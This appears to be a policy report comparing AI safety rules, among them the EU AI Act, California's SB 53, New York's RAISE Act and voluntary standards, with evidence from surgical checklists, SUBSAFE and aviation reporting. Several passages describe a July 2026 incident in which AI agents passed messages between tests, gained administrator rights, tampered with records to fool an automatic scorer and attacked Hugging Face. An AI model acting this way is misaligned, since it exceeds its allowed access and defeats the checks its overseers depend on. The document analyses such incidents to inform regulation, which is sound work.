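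Providers also need a quality management system. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 elements that the system must cover in writing, from test procedures to record-keeping. The last is an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Uber's self-driving unit had no manager responsible only for safety, and a duty like this would at least have required it to write down who was responsible. But a company can name someone who has neither the time nor the power to do the job. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes a draft European standard, prEN 18286, that turns the duty into controls an organisation can audit. It is easier for an auditor to check that a document names a responsible manager than to check whether that manager has ever delayed a release.

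### Human oversight and automation bias

The EU AI Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of this bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

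Requiring awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial still did much worse when the advice was wrong. The Act also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that a clear standard for effective oversight is still hard to define. One possible standard is the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch, which would be better evidence of effective oversight than their signature on each case.

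The division between provider and deployer also creates a difficulty. In the hospital, the supplier chose the large green numeral and the hospital removed the second nurse, and each could argue that its own choice was acceptable if the other had done its part. "Necessary support" might include enough staff on the night shift, but the Act does not set a staffing level for hospitals.

When AI is used to identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this for police, border control and asylum, where a false match could do particular harm.

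### AI literacy

The AI literacy duty has applied to providers and deployers of any AI system since February 2025. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to help staff learn, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge. The duty includes contractors who use AI on an organisation's behalf, according to *AI literacy* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

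The new wording is easier to comply with and harder to enforce, because a hospital that circulates a short video has taken a measure even if the night nurse learns nothing about when the tool fails.

### Reporting a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems. Suppose the supplier learns on 1 March that its tool ranked a patient too low and that she has suffered lasting damage to her heart. It must report as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that the tool contributed, and by 16 March at the latest. If she had died, the deadline would be 11 March. Suppliers must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. If the tool counts as a medical device, separate rules cover most of this reporting.

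Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reports that the Commission considers an indirect causal link enough to trigger the duty to report. The supplier would therefore have to report even if a nurse had accepted the rank. If the hospital cannot reach the supplier, for example because the supplier does not answer within 24 hours, the hospital takes over the supplier's duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked 30*. Both law firms describe a draft of the guidance.

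After reporting, the supplier must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule is sensible because repairs can destroy evidence. For example, when OpenAI's engineers rebuilt their package service in July 2026, they accidentally wiped the agents' message board.

The supplier knows its product best, but it has no access to the hospital's staffing decisions and no reason to criticise its own sales targets. The Act does not require anyone to investigate these organisational factors. It also defines a serious incident by the harm that follows, so nobody would have had to report the failure if a passing doctor had noticed the patient in time.

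The incident-reporting rule has a less clear start date than the other duties. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027. Providers will probably have little to report under the rule before then.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate EU rules cover general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks to society as a whole, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must show that it meets its legal duties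 in some other way.

The safety chapter of the code is closer than the AI Act to the theories of organisational accidents. Signatories commit to assigning responsibility for systemic risk at every level of their organisation, with different people overseeing the risk, managing it and checking the work. They also commit to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The code then calls for a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs of one. In such a culture, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risks are sufficiently independent. Employees say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, people use the internal reporting channels, and someone acts on the reports.

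The last three signs are the most useful because they concern what happens at work rather than what a policy contains. An anonymous survey could show whether staff had seen a test continue after an alert, which the AI Safety Index could not find out by questioning the company. But the company runs the survey, and the code does not require it to publish the answers. Silbey would also object that managers cannot install a culture by working through a list. This objection only partly applies to the code, because managers do control independence and resources.

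### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its full set of duties applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover internal governance and risks from models the company uses only internally. The company chooses most of the content, but can be fined up to $1 million each time it fails to follow the framework.

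If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The published reasons would help with the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, which depends on whether companies change their policies in response to new evidence or to competitors. Researchers could compare the stated reasons with what a competitor had done shortly before.

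Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

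It is debatable whether OpenAI's July 2026 incident meets that definition. The agents tampered with records, and the test measured hacking rather than deception. But they tampered with them mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and a lawyer could argue that this did not demonstrate a higher risk of mass death. A definition that included any unauthorised escape from a test environment would have avoided the argument.

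### Other American laws and independent audits

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. With such a short deadline, the first report will often contain little about causes, but a regulator that learns of an incident early has a better chance of getting the company to preserve the evidence.

Two other California laws of 2026 concern outside checks. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would verify the safety of AI. AB 1405 began as a proposal to register AI auditors with the state and set standards for their conduct. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 includes outside auditors, internal controls and board committees.

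Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine a whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses its models internally, because tests of a single model miss risks that arise elsewhere. They want auditors to be able to read governance records and interview staff. An auditor with that access could have asked OpenAI why its monitoring left out the evaluations in which the July attack began.

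Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A basic audit can therefore be honest and independent and still reach the wrong conclusion if the company misleads the auditor, as Boeing's technical pilots misled the FAA and Australian departments misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt.

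Another weakness is that companies that choose and pay their own auditors can replace any that are too critical. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. To keep audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise", they also want a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, as one does for American financial auditors. The government would have to approve the body's standards.

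### The federal challenge to state laws

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome.

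The order does not repeal any state law. That would require an act of Congress or a successful court case, so developers still have to comply. The best argument for a single federal law is that companies now face different definitions and deadlines for reporting the same event, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But if the state laws were removed before Congress passed one, most of these duties would have no binding equivalent in the United States.

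### Two voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. One of its four functions, Govern, covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Under Govern, executive leaders are expected to take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. A company could meet this expectation by requiring a named executive to sign each release decision, with any unresolved objections attached. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol raised objections that did not reach NASA's top officials. A similar sign-off requirement would have made it harder for those officials to be left uninformed.

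ISO/IEC 42001, also published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies can hire an outside body to certify that they meet it. One of its controls calls for a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system throughout the system's life. These concerns don't have to involve a breach of the law, so they could include a nurse's suspicion that a tool ranks some patients too low.

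A company chooses which parts of its business to certify, and it can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. A customer should therefore check what the certificate covers.

### The duties by factor

The table sorts the main duties by the factor each mainly addresses. "High-risk dates" means 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. "€15m or 3%" means a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms fined over high-risk systems, the maximum is the lower of the two.

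| Factor | Duty | Who is bound | Start date | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Quality management and an accountability framework (AI Act) | Providers of high-risk AI | High-risk dates | National authorities, and outside assessors for some systems | €15m or 3% |
| Organisational | Competent overseers with authority and support (AI Act) | Deployers of high-risk AI | High-risk dates | National authorities | €15m or 3% |
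| Organisational | Publish a safety framework and follow it (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | January 2026 | California's attorney general | Up to $1m per violation |
| Communicative | Report serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days (AI Act) | Providers of high-risk AI | August 2026, in practice the high-risk dates | National authorities | Mostly set by member states |
| Communicative | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (SB 53) | Frontier developers | January 2026 | State emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1m per violation, for large developers |
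| Communicative | Report safety incidents within 72 hours (RAISE Act) | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | New York's financial regulator and attorney general | Up to $1m, then up to $3m |
| Communicative | Provide an anonymous channel for safety concerns (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | January 2026 | Courts, if an employee sues | Court orders and legal costs |
| Cultural | Support AI literacy (AI Act) | Providers and deployers of any AI | February 2025, weaker since July 2026 | National authorities | Mostly set by member states |
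| Cultural | Promote a healthy risk culture (code of practice) | Companies that signed the safety chapter | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office | €15m or 3%, for breaching the underlying legal duty |
| Contextual | Manage foreseeable risks in the setting of use (AI Act) | Providers of high-risk AI | High-risk dates | National authorities | €15m or 3% |
| Aesthetic, in part | Design displays and controls that allow oversight (AI Act) | Providers of high-risk AI | High-risk dates | National authorities | €15m or 3% |

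Aesthetic factors get the least attention here, although separate rules cover companion chatbots and car door releases.

Under the EU AI Act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to 3 per cent of it, or €300 million, whereas the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. The smaller fine will not deter a large company by itself, although the bad publicity and a court case might.

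The AI Office directly supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the Omnibus, it can fine these companies for breaking any part of the Act that applies to them, including duties, such as AI literacy, for which other companies face only national penalties. It can also inspect their premises and charge them up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day they refuse to cooperate. METR had none of these powers when OpenAI let it investigate the July attack.

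### From legal text to a report

Suppose an on-call engineer at a large Californian AI developer gets an alert that agents in separate tests are exchanging messages and that one has obtained administrator rights. Her manager lets the test continue, which she thinks is dangerous.

SB 53 specifically protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The on-call engineer probably qualifies. A colleague who maintains the package service and notices the messages may not, and a contractor would not, although other employment laws might protect them.

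The engineer also needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The danger would be hard to argue from a few strange messages. A violation is easier to argue if the company's published framework promises to stop a test after a breach of containment, because the company must follow its framework. A vague framework therefore protects staff less than a specific one.

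An employee who thinks her company has broken its framework can report this to a manager with authority over her, a colleague with the power to investigate, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. She can also use the company's anonymous channel. She should write down what she saw, when she saw it and which part of the framework she thinks the company has broken.

Her manager must not punish her for reporting, and the company may not enforce a contract that forbids such reports. If she sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to, say, a demotion, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted her anyway. A careful manager would therefore pass the report on, record what the company does about it and not try to identify an anonymous sender. The company must update the sender every month and show reports and responses to its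 officers and directors at least every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

These steps let concerns bypass the layers of management where warnings tend to weaken, but they are slow. OpenAI's alert came on 27 June, and the attack on Hugging Face began 13 days later, on 10 July. If someone had filed a report on the day of the alert, the first monthly update would not have been due until two weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for on-call staff is much better suited to a test that is already running.

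European law protects more kinds of people but covers fewer kinds of concern. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the provision that applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees. It requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that the AI Office opened its own form for whistleblowers in November 2025, before the legal protection began on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be late in applying the protection.

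The directive covers only breaches of the law. Until December 2027, a supplier of triage tools has no duty under the AI Act to manage its risks, so an engineer who reports poor risk management before then may struggle to show that she has reported a breach.

### What the texts leave out

The AI Act, the code of practice, SB 53 and the two standards do not require a company to give its safety staff the authority to stop a launch. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop button for people who use a high-risk system, but gives no equivalent to people inside the company who think the system should not go on sale. The code requires signatories to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria, and the executives who want to launch can make the judgement.

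These texts contain almost as little about pressure to release. The closest provisions are the code's reference to incentives and an appendix that treats 20 business days as a sign of adequate time for most evaluations. None limits bonuses for shipping on time or requires a company to record that it shortened a test to meet a deadline. Yet haste and incentives are among the best-documented contributors to the accidents at NASA, Boeing and Uber.

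Legislators have a reason not to regulate schedules and vetoes. A schedule is not dangerous in itself, and a regulator would find it hard to decide when one is too rushed. A veto can also do harm if the person who holds it has no reason to approve anything. A more modest rule would require companies to record every formal objection to a release, who overruled it and why, and to show the record to the regulator on request. The company would still make the decision, but it would find it harder to claim later that nobody had objected.

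The other large gap is in the reporting of near misses. Under the code, companies should include data on near misses when they report a related serious incident, but most of the duty to report begins only after harm. Aviation investigators, by contrast, also examine serious incidents that harmed nobody.

### Too much detail or too little force

Critics of detailed rules argue that such rules burden small firms most. If complying takes two full-time employees, that is a fifth of the staff at a company of ten and 0.2 per cent at a company of a thousand. The EU has largely accepted this argument. Lawmakers wrote in the recitals of the Omnibus that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected, and they extended simplified quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

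A company's size is a poor guide to the danger its products pose, however. A company of ten people can sell a triage tool to a hundred hospitals. The Act tries to address this by allowing small firms simpler procedures while requiring the same level of protection. That is reasonable in principle, but an assessor has to decide when the simpler paperwork is inadequate. The argument about the burden on small firms is much weaker against SB 53, whose fullest duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

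Detailed rules may also lock in practices that are still immature. Companies currently monitor some models by reading the reasoning the models write before acting. A law requiring this would become useless if later models stopped reasoning in readable text, and companies might keep doing it only because inspectors asked. Rules about responsibility, reporting and retaliation carry less of this risk because they do not depend on how a model works.

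Companies can adopt voluntary commitments quickly. The White House accord came about two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, while the EU's main high-risk duties will start more than three years after the Act became law. But voluntary commitments bind only the companies willing to make them, and only for as long as they remain willing. The AI Safety Index found that four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Companies are most likely to drop such a pledge when a competitor is ahead, which is also when they face the most pressure to cut corners.

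SB 53 combines the two approaches by letting a company write its own framework and then enforcing it. This allows practice to improve without a new law. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove specific promises, because a vague commitment to "take appropriate measures" is hard to break. An outside auditor could counter that by judging whether the framework is good enough, as well as whether the company followed it.

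## Whether rules aimed at organisations prevent accidents

The EU AI Act, the code of practice and SB 53 all rely heavily on management-based regulation. Governments have used the same approach for food, chemicals and pollution since the 1990s, and hospitals, airlines and the US Navy have run related programmes. For a few of these, there is a credible comparison with similar organisations that had no such programme, but for others the only evidence is a good record.

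### Why regulators leave the plan to the firm

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three ways to regulate a risk. A technology rule prescribes equipment or a method, such as a guard on a saw. A performance rule limits the result, such as the amount of a chemical in the air. A management-based rule leaves the firm to plan how it will control the risk. Technology rules suit industries where firms are alike and change slowly, and performance rules suit results that a regulator can measure cheaply. Management-based rules are most useful when neither condition holds.

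Meat processing is an example. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much for one prescribed method to suit them all. Since the late 1990s, processors have therefore had to identify the points in production where they can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it and record what they do when a limit is not met. A ham producer might set a minimum temperature for the centre of each ham and hold back any batch that falls short.

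Frontier AI fits this description well because there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, catastrophes are too rare to count, and the technology changes within months. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) notes that people sometimes mislabel management-based rules as performance rules. The difference matters because a firm can take every step a management-based rule requires and still have an accident.

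The approach relies on firms knowing their own hazards better than inspectors do, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only the firm would notice are the easiest for it to leave out of its plan. In early inspections of food companies, the Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line it had chosen to inspect was not running. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still broke it. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but when it reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, mostly because of incomplete hazard analyses.

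Even so, *Salmonella* became about 10 to 60 per cent less common in meat after the rule, depending on the product. This suggests that imperfect compliance can still help, although Coglianese and Lazer caution that such figures do not control for other changes. They also cite a 40 per cent fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997. This is weaker evidence, because the two main federal rules on chemical accidents date from 1992 and 1996, so some of the fall may have come before either.

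### Planning duties and toxic releases

In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories that had to do this with those that did not, across just over 31,000 factories. Those with the requirement reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. National trends, such as cleaner equipment, cannot explain the difference, though the 14 states may also have differed in other ways.

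Comparison with places that have no such programme matters because before-and-after figures alone can overstate a programme's effect. Massachusetts credited its planning law, one of the best known, with part of an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states without comparable programmes also did better than the national average.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which compares states that adopted pollution prevention programmes at different times, also reports strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. But Bennear relied on releases that the plants reported themselves, so part of any measured fall could reflect changes in reporting. Planning duties therefore have some credible support, but mainly for reducing a routine harm that plants measure every year. Firms get much less feedback on whether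 their plans prevent rare accidents.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist mainly addresses poor communication. It has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, mention any allergies and introduce themselves by name.

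A 2009 study introduced a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and compared patients before and after. Deaths fell by almost half. Thousands of hospitals then adopted the checklist, and from July 2010 Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before adoption with about 106,000 afterwards, at 101 hospitals.

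| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (2009) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, all patients | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Ontario, inpatients only | 1.71% | 1.58% | No significant change | No significant change |

None of the changes in Ontario's rows was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, so the checklist may still have had an effect. A 20 per cent fall would have meant about 150 fewer deaths in the three months studied after adoption, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation. But the results rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

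There are four main explanations for the difference.

- Ontario's patients were at lower risk, so there was less room for improvement. This can explain little, because Ontario's inpatients died about as often as the patients in the 2009 study and still did not benefit to the same degree.
- Staff may have ticked the boxes without using the list properly. Ontario's hospitals reported compliance of at least 98 per cent after June 2010, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports the doubts of the patient safety expert Lucian Leape. At a Dutch hospital that required the checklist, staff fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations.
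- Ontario did not require formal team training. Apart from the 2009 study, those with large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive training or used a much longer list that covered the whole hospital stay.
- The 2009 study may have exaggerated the effect. Staff who know that researchers are watching often work more carefully, and journals are more likely to publish improvements than failures.

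The Dutch data seem to support the second explanation. After the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death fell by about three-quarters for patients whose checklist was complete, but did not fall for the others. However, staff may skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding heavily and there is no time for it. Such patients are more likely to die with or without a checklist, and Urbach and colleagues think this selection explains much of the pattern.

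Later evidence suggests that the checklist probably does some good. In 2015 Arvid Haugen and colleagues published a trial in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals began using it in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but that could have been due to chance. In South Carolina, death rates fell at the 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with training and coaching, but not at the state's other hospitals. Hospitals that volunteer for a demanding programme and finish it probably have better managers than most, which may explain some of the difference.

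The most convincing account therefore combines the second and third explanations with some exaggeration in the first study. HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed* quotes Urbach's own suggestion that a mandate may fail if hospitals don't "buy into the program". Ontario also chose the wrong measure. It made hospitals publish how often they completed a checklist, but a team can complete one without anyone listening to the answers.

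### Training crews to speak up

Airlines developed crew resource management, a form of teamwork training, after accidents such as Tenerife. Junior crew members practise challenging a captain, captains practise inviting challenges, and instructors review simulated flights with the crew. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training. Participants generally liked it, and their attitudes and behaviour usually improved, but its effect on accidents was unclear.

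Accidents are so rare that the effect of training on them is very hard to measure. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and one serious accident per million flights would have an accident every two years on average. If training halved the rate, that would become one every four years, and it could take decades to distinguish the improvement from luck.

Surgery has more deaths to compare. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied similar training in American veterans' hospitals. The annual surgical death rate fell by 18 per cent in 74 trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in 34 that had not yet had the training. The comparison is credible, but the trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups ended at 14. Some of the larger fall could therefore have happened without the training, because unusually high rates tend to move back towards the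 average. Deaths still fell more in the trained group when it was compared with similar hospitals.

Training has reasonable support in surgery. In aviation, there is good evidence that it improves behaviour, but not that it reduces accidents. The programmes that did best gave people repeated practice and changed how they worked together, neither of which a slide presentation on safety culture does.

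### Confidential reporting and SUBSAFE

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Staff remove identifying details before they share a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

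The system has clearly succeeded in getting people to report. It has collected more than two million reports and regularly warns airlines and airports about hazards. It has plausibly reduced accidents too, but that effect has not been measured. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, weather radar, collision warnings and training have also improved, and there is no comparable country or airline without the reports to compare against.

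SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The programme certifies a submarine only if the Navy has documents proving that each critical part is the right part, correctly made and installed. A weld with a missing inspection record fails even if it is probably sound. The Navy gives different officials the jobs of managing the submarine project, setting its technical standards and checking compliance, so the person responsible for the schedule cannot waive a requirement alone.

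The evidence favours SUBSAFE, but much less strongly than its supporters' usual figures suggest. They often point out that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. If that were the right comparison, luck would be an almost impossible explanation for the programme's later record. But many of the 16 were primitive boats, and the causes included collisions and fires that SUBSAFE does not address. Between 1945 and 1963, Thresher was the only loss of the kind the programme is meant to prevent. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, the Navy would expect 2.5 in the next 45 years and have about an 8 per cent chance of none.

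### How such rules fail

A common failure is symbolic compliance. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that perform risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. For example, BP's plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico mentioned walruses, which do not live there. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in 2010 and caused a huge spill, a congressional committee found that other large oil companies had almost identical plans, some of which also mentioned walruses. The companies had met a duty to have a plan, but whoever approved the plans had evidently not considered whether they suited the Gulf.

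The US regulator had accepted these plans. It also leased drilling areas and collected billions of dollars from the companies it regulated, so it had a reason to keep them drilling. Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Coglianese and Lazer think vague management rules make capture more likely, because a sympathetic inspector can always find a plan "appropriate". But detailed rules remove the flexibility that justifies regulating management in the first place. Letting companies do some of the regulator's work can have a similar effect to capture, as when Boeing's own employees certified parts of the 737 MAX.

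New York City's law on hiring algorithms failed because few employers seem to have complied with it. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 24/40, or 0.6. The law does not set a passing score, so an employer may publish that ratio and keep using the tool.

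For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, because the law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination.

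New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found 17 potential cases. The city relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Candidates also have little reason to complain about a tool nobody has told them about. Most employers never published an audit, so the law's failure is not good evidence that audits are useless. It shows that an audit duty needs a clear scope, a list of who is covered and a regulator who checks without waiting for complaints.

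### Independent audits of AI companies

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made audits more honest by changing the auditors' incentives. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some of 473 factories to a different system, in which auditors were allocated at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The auditors' skills were much the same in both systems, so skill does not explain the improvement.

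AI companies do not yet meet this condition, because they generally choose their own evaluators and set the terms of access. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. The Gujarat results are a good reason to treat auditor independence as central to the proposal, because without it AI audits could produce false readings, as the ordinary system did there.

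Safety culture is also harder to audit than a chimney, which a second auditor can measure again. Two people who interview the same engineers may reach different conclusions about their culture. Auditors could reduce this problem by checking specific behaviour, such as how often staff paused a run after a severe alert. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, with new reviews after serious incidents or major releases. This would suit AI better than New York City's annual audit, because a company can change its models and safeguards several times in a year.

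### An accident investigation board

Barkett and colleagues want AI to have a counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's work depends on laws that require airlines to report accidents, preserve the wreckage and carry recorders that meet a common standard. Aircraft of the same type also keep flying for decades, so a finding about one crash can prevent another. No controlled comparison shows how many accidents such boards prevent, but many of their recommendations have led to identifiable repairs.

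AI companies keep detailed logs, but they largely decide what to record and how long to keep it. Their models may also be obsolete before an investigation ends. An accident investigation board would therefore learn more of lasting value by studying the organisation, for example why an alert did not stop a test, than by studying the faults of one model.

In 2022 the United States created a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB. In 2024 the board reported on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service and called the company's security culture inadequate. But it could not compel anyone to provide evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating a major intrusion into American telephone networks. No such board exists for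 AI companies at present. One would need the legal power to compel evidence, and members whom the government could not easily remove.

### No-fault reporting

Barkett and colleagues also propose an anonymous, no-fault system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Pilots began to trust that system when the reports went to an organisation that could not punish them, and the promise of a waived penalty gave them a reason to report. Internal channels at AI companies do not meet this condition because the employer receives the report, and neither does a channel to an attorney general, who could prosecute the company and perhaps the person who made the mistake.

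Anonymity would also be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and a report about a misheard clearance could come from almost any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and perhaps ten people know about a particular failed test. Removing names would not hide the company, and removing enough detail to hide it might make the report useless.

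A neutral body could still publish warnings that combine several reports, and could accept reports from the much larger number of firms that use AI agents. The law would have to protect the reports from lawsuits and waive penalties for honest mistakes by individuals, though not for reckless decisions by companies. The proposal is probably worth trying early because it is cheap and does not require agreement on how to measure safety.

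### Safety staff who can stop a release

Barkett and colleagues want safety teams to have the authority to delay or halt a release, even if the managers responsible for shipping it object. SUBSAFE is the best precedent. It requires those who want a submarine to sail to show that it is safe. Its officials can refuse certification because the Navy has defined in advance what evidence it needs and accepts the delay if that evidence is missing.

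There is weaker evidence that a separate reporting line prevents accidents on its own. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA gave technical authority to engineers outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. The shuttle then flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. But it had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would still have had about a 68 per cent chance of completing 22 flights safely.

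AI companies mostly lack the conditions that SUBSAFE relied on. They can write down in advance which tests a model must pass, but they disagree about which tests are sufficient, and a delay may let a competitor release first. Without an agreed standard, a safety officer with a formal veto would have to defend each refusal against the company's commercial interest, and she might lose her job after using the veto once. A more realistic first step is a formal record of objections. Barkett and colleagues would also require a written answer to each objection, sent to someone outside the release team.

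### Limits fixed in advance

Site reliability engineering, a method Google developed for running large online services, uses a more automatic rule for halting releases. The team that builds a service and the team that runs it agree on an acceptable failure rate, called an error budget. If the target is 99.9 per cent availability, the service may be down for 0.1 per cent of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the developers stop releasing new features and work on reliability until it is back within its budget. Because both teams accepted the rule beforehand, nobody has to win an argument about safety on the day of a release.

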